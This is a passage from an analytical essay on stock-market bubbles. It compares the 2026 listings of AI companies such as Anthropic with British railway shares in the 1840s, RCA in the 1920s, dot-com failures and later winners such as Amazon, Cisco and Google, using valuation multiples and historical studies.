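For comparison, the chance of such a crash in a randomly chosen two-year period was 14%, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Is It Possible to Identify Bubbles?* (2017).

Fama was still right about average returns. After a sharp rise, the average industry did about as well as the market over the next two years, because the industries that didn't crash often kept climbing. Health-care shares, for example, more than doubled between 1976 and 1978, then gained over 65% a year for another three years. Greenwood and colleagues found that even the industries that crashed rose a further 30% on average before peaking, about six months after first meeting the study's test. In 17 of the 21 crashes, the industry lost at least 20% in a single month, according to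 The Irrelevant Investor.

Some signs were more common before crashes: share prices had become more volatile, companies had issued more shares, the rise had accelerated, and newer companies had gained more than older ones. Heavy trading didn't help predict crashes, because it was also common in booms that didn't crash. Sales growth didn't help in the US data either, although it had some predictive power abroad.

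Industries with fast-growing sales crashed too, which weakens the argument that AI companies are safe because their revenue is real. But probably none of those industries grew as fast as Anthropic. The 40 cases are also not fully independent, since four were parts of the dot-com boom and several others came from 1929.

AI companies show two of the warning signs. SpaceX and Anthropic raised about $195 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's share price has moved by more than half in under three weeks. The frontier companies have traded for less than a year, so whether AI shares have risen enough to qualify depends on which companies count as the industry.

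### British railways in the 1840s

In the early 1840s, Britain's best railways paid dividends of around 10% a year, and promoters of new lines promised the same. Share prices roughly doubled between early 1843 and August 1845, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of track. By 1847 railway construction cost about 7% of national income, almost twice what Britain spent on its army and navy.

Railways succeeded as a technology in 1840s Britain, but their shareholders did badly. The network grew from about 2,000 miles at the start of 1844 to about 6,000 by the end of 1850, and railway revenue more than doubled. Yet by 1850 share prices had fallen by about two-thirds from their peak, and the London and North Western, one of the strongest companies, had cut its dividend from 10% to about 5%.

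Returns were low because the railways' revenue was small relative to the money invested in them. By 1850 they had raised about £240 million and took in about £13 million a year. Running costs used somewhat under half of that revenue, leaving roughly £7 million, or 3% of the money invested. To earn 10%, the railways would have needed revenue of about £44 million, more than three times what they had.

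The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko argued in *Collective Hallucinations and Inefficient Markets* (2010) that investors could have foreseen that revenue would fall short. They had reliable figures on traffic and revenue, and could have compared the revenue the new railway lines needed with any plausible demand for travel, as several prominent critics did. Investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, carried on until the lines opened and did not bring in the expected revenue.

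In *The Greatest Bubble in History* (2010), Gareth Campbell and John Turner, financial historians at Queen's University Belfast, compared railway shares with those of other companies and found that railways were not obviously overpriced even at the peak. Prices were in line with dividends, which were high and still growing. In separate work, they found that many of the investors were experienced businessmen rather than naive savers.

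Both accounts can be right because they concern different questions. Campbell and Turner tested whether railway shares were reasonably priced compared with other shares, given dividends over the next year or two. Odlyzko asked whether the whole network could ever earn what its owners expected. If everyone looks only a short way ahead, shares can be reasonably priced by Campbell and Turner's test even though the network can never earn that much.

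The way investors paid for shares made their losses worse. A buyer often put down about a tenth of a share's face value and had to pay the rest whenever the company demanded it for construction. Someone who had paid £2 towards a £20 share could lose the whole deposit if the price fell by £2, and still owe £18. These demands peaked in the late 1840s, as share prices were falling, and many investors had to sell other shares to meet them.

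### Radio in the 1920s

Radio could bring entertainment and news into every home. General Electric set up the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in 1919, and RCA soon controlled many of the most important radio patents. By 1930, a decade after regular broadcasting began, about 40% of American households owned a radio.

RCA's shares rose from about $85 to $420 during 1928. After a five-for-one split, they reached nearly $115 in 1929. By 1932 they had fallen to $2.50, a loss of 98%. They didn't regain the 1929 high until the 1960s, when RCA was a leading maker of televisions and its revenue was about eight times as high.

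At its peak, RCA was worth about $750 million. That was only four times its 1929 revenue of $182 million, a lower multiple than that of any of the AI companies, but about 73 times its earnings, because RCA kept less than six cents of each dollar of revenue as profit for ordinary shareholders.

Tom Nicholas, an economic historian at Harvard Business School, asked whether investors in the 1920s had been foolish about technology in general. In *Does Innovation Cause Stock Market Runups?* (2008), he measured the importance of listed companies' patents by counting how often patents granted after 1975 cited them. Investors couldn't have known about those citations, yet they paid more for companies whose patents later proved influential. The 1929 crash also didn't reduce the value of patents relative to factories and machines.

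Nicholas's results suggest that investors in the 1920s had some skill in picking important inventions, but that it earned them little. For most of the 1930s, high-technology companies' shares did no better than other companies' shares after allowing for risk. If a share's price already includes an invention's future success, a buyer who is right about the invention can still earn only an ordinary return, or lose money when the whole market falls.

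### The dot-com boom

In the late 1990s, investors expected shopping, media and telephone calls to move to the internet. Most of this happened, but slowly. Americans bought about $28 billion of goods online in 2000, less than 1% of retail sales. By 2024 they bought about $1.2 trillion, or 16%.

The Nasdaq Composite index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 and took 15 years to regain its peak. New companies did worse than the market. Ritter's averages with and without 1999 and 2000 imply that the 856 companies that listed in those two years lost an average of 53% over three years from their first day's closing price.

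Webvan, an online grocer, was worth about $8 billion after its first day of trading in November 1999. Its revenue for that year was $13 million, so investors paid about 600 times sales. The company had ordered expensive automated warehouses before it knew how many customers it would have, and it went bankrupt in July 2001. Pets.com, which sold pet food online, lasted nine months as a listed company. Chewy, a later company, now sells more than $11 billion of pet products a year, mostly online.

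The largest losses were in telecommunications. WorldCom, which ran much of the internet's network, encouraged the belief that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found in 1998 that it was doubling about once a year. Telephone companies had borrowed heavily to lay cable for the faster growth. Prices for capacity collapsed, and when WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, its shareholders got nothing.

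### McNealy's arithmetic

Sun Microsystems sold the powerful computers that many websites ran on. Its shares peaked at $64, which valued the company at about ten times its annual revenue. In a 2002 interview with BusinessWeek, its chief executive, Scott McNealy, said that to pay investors back in ten years at that price, Sun would have had to give them all of its revenue as dividends, spend nothing on parts, staff, research or tax, and keep its revenue from falling. He asked how anyone could have thought $64 was a sensible price.

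Sun Microsystems' revenue fell by almost a third in the year after its 2001 peak. Oracle bought the company in 2010 at a price equivalent to about $2.40 for each share that had once traded at $64.

McNealy left out growth, which makes an enormous difference. If a company's revenue grows at a yearly rate g, the share of revenue it must pay out to return the purchase price in ten years is

required margin = M × g ÷ [(1 + g) × ((1 + g)¹⁰ − 1)]

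where M is the price-to-sales multiple. The table compares Sun with Anthropic at its offer price, using its fully diluted valuation and third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| Yearly growth for ten years | Sun at 10 times sales | Anthropic at 23 times sales |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 228% |
| 20% | 32% | 73% |
| 30% | 18% | 41% |
| 50% | 6% | 13% |

A payback calculation ignores interest, which makes a share look cheaper than it is. It also ignores what the company will be worth after ten years, which may be most of a growing company's value. The table is most useful for showing how much a reasonable price depends on growth. Sun's price was reasonable if its revenue could grow 30% a year for a decade, but absurd if growth was about to stop.

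### Four companies that succeeded

Amazon, Cisco, Google and Facebook all became much larger after investors paid high prices for them. Cisco, which makes networking equipment, went public in 1990, so its row starts at its share-price peak in March 2000. The multiples are based on outstanding shares and trailing revenue, and the falls are based on closing prices.

| Company | Trailing revenue | Revenue growth | Price-to-sales | Largest later fall | Years to regain the earlier peak |
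|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, 1997 IPO | $31 million | eighteenfold | 14 | 94% | 10 |
| Cisco, 2000 peak | $15 billion | 53% | 37 | 89% | almost 26 |
| Google, 2004 IPO | $2.3 billion | 125% | 10 | 65% | 5 |
| Facebook, 2012 IPO | $4.0 billion | 45% | 20 | 77% | 2.4 |

Amazon's split-adjusted share price fell from $107 in December 1999 to $6 in 2001, but investors who bought at the IPO had paid $1.50 and still had four times their money. Those who bought at the peak waited ten years to break even, although they too were right that Amazon would dominate online shopping.

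Facebook's investors had a shorter wait, but the shares fell from their offer price of $38 to about $17.55 within four months and stayed below $38 for more than a year, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *The Professor Who Tracks Every US IPO Just Issued a Warning* (2026). The larger fall in the table came a decade later, when the company, by then called Meta, was spending heavily on virtual reality.

Cisco's revenue tripled between 2000 and 2025, and its profit nearly quadrupled. But its share price didn't pass its 2000 high until December 2025, although investors who bought at the peak would have broken even sooner with dividends included. Much of the recovery came from buybacks, which had cut the number of shares by about two-fifths. The company was still worth over 40% less than at its peak, because its market value had fallen from 37 times revenue to about 6 times.

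Google's revenue grew about 170-fold between its IPO and the end of 2025, and the company's value grew with it. Its parent, Alphabet, was then worth about ten times its revenue, the same as at the IPO, so investors had gained without a rise in the multiple.

### The companies people forget

Amazon, Google and Facebook make high IPO prices look like bargains because people choose these examples knowing that the companies succeeded. An investor in 1999 had to choose among hundreds of internet companies, and many analysts could give reasons to expect Webvan, which went bankrupt in 2001, to succeed.

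A stock's early returns are also an unreliable guide to its later ones. Yahoo had the highest three-year return of all the IPOs in Ritter's sample. Its shares rose 154% on their first day in April 1996 and another 3,590% over the next three years. Yahoo was worth about $125 billion at its peak in 2000, but in 2017 it sold its main internet business to Verizon for $4.5 billion. Apple's shares, by contrast, trailed the market for their first 22 years, according to Ritter, and most of their gains came later.

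Remembering only the crash can also bias people in the opposite direction. Nvidia listed in January 1999 at a value of about $600 million and is now worth more than $4 trillion. An investor who put the same amount into each of the 856 companies that listed in 1999 and 2000, and never sold, would have multiplied their money several times even if every company except Nvidia had gone to zero. This is the best historical support for buying a whole group of risky companies. But the strategy required holding Nvidia for more than 25 years, through two falls of over 80%, and it worked only because Nvidia was tiny when it listed.

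### How well do these precedents fit the AI companies?

Anthropic and SpaceX are far larger than the companies that listed in earlier booms. Together they were worth about $3.4 trillion at their first-day closing prices, counting only outstanding shares. In an earlier edition of his statistics, Ritter (2025) valued all 856 IPOs of 1999 and 2000 at a combined $1.29 trillion at their first-day closing prices, or about $2.5 trillion in today's money.

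They also have the revenue that most dot-com companies lacked. Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, the rate at which WorldCom wrongly claimed internet traffic was growing. Of the four companies in the table above, only Amazon was growing faster, and its revenue was about a thousandth of Anthropic's. Webvan is therefore a poor comparison for Anthropic, although it is a somewhat better one for Zhipu and MiniMax, which each listed with revenue of about $65 million and large losses.

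Fixed costs make the AI companies look more like the railways and telephone networks than like Google, which was already profitable when it listed. Like the railways, Anthropic has ordered capacity for customers it doesn't have yet. Its purchase and lease commitments are about 13 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Amazon's debt in 2000 was about three-quarters of its annual revenue, and many investors feared it would go bankrupt. Anthropic's commitments are less rigid than debt, however, and the company has almost $250 billion of cash.

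Anthropic's shareholders are better protected than the railways' were, because they have paid for their shares in full and cannot be asked for more money. If Anthropic needs more cash, it has to borrow or sell new shares.

The greatest difference is that Anthropic has less room left to grow than Google had at its IPO. Ritter told Charles Schwab that almost all the gains from companies like Google came after the IPO. Google was worth $28 billion at the end of its first day and is now worth more than $4 trillion, a gain of about 25% a year for 22 years. If Anthropic's revenue grew 170-fold, as Google's did, it would exceed $11 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the world economy.

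In the current boom, private investors have already collected the early gains. PitchBook's *Mega IPOs Could Threaten 2026 IPO Class* (2026) estimated that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic could together create more value by listing than all venture-backed IPOs since 2000 combined. For investors who bought at the IPO to make ten times their money, Amazon, which listed in 1997, had to reach a value of $4.3 billion, while Anthropic would have to reach about $16 trillion.

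Cisco at its peak is the closest precedent for Anthropic in size and multiple. Its trailing revenue was about $29 billion in today's money, compared with Anthropic's $35 billion, and Cisco traded at 37 times sales, the same as Anthropic at its first close. Unlike Anthropic, Cisco was solidly profitable, but Anthropic is growing much faster. Three years after the peak, Cisco's annual revenue was no higher than in its 2000 financial year, and a buyer at the peak had paid 29 times that revenue. If Anthropic meets its forecast for 2028, a buyer at the offer price will have paid about 8 times that year's revenue.
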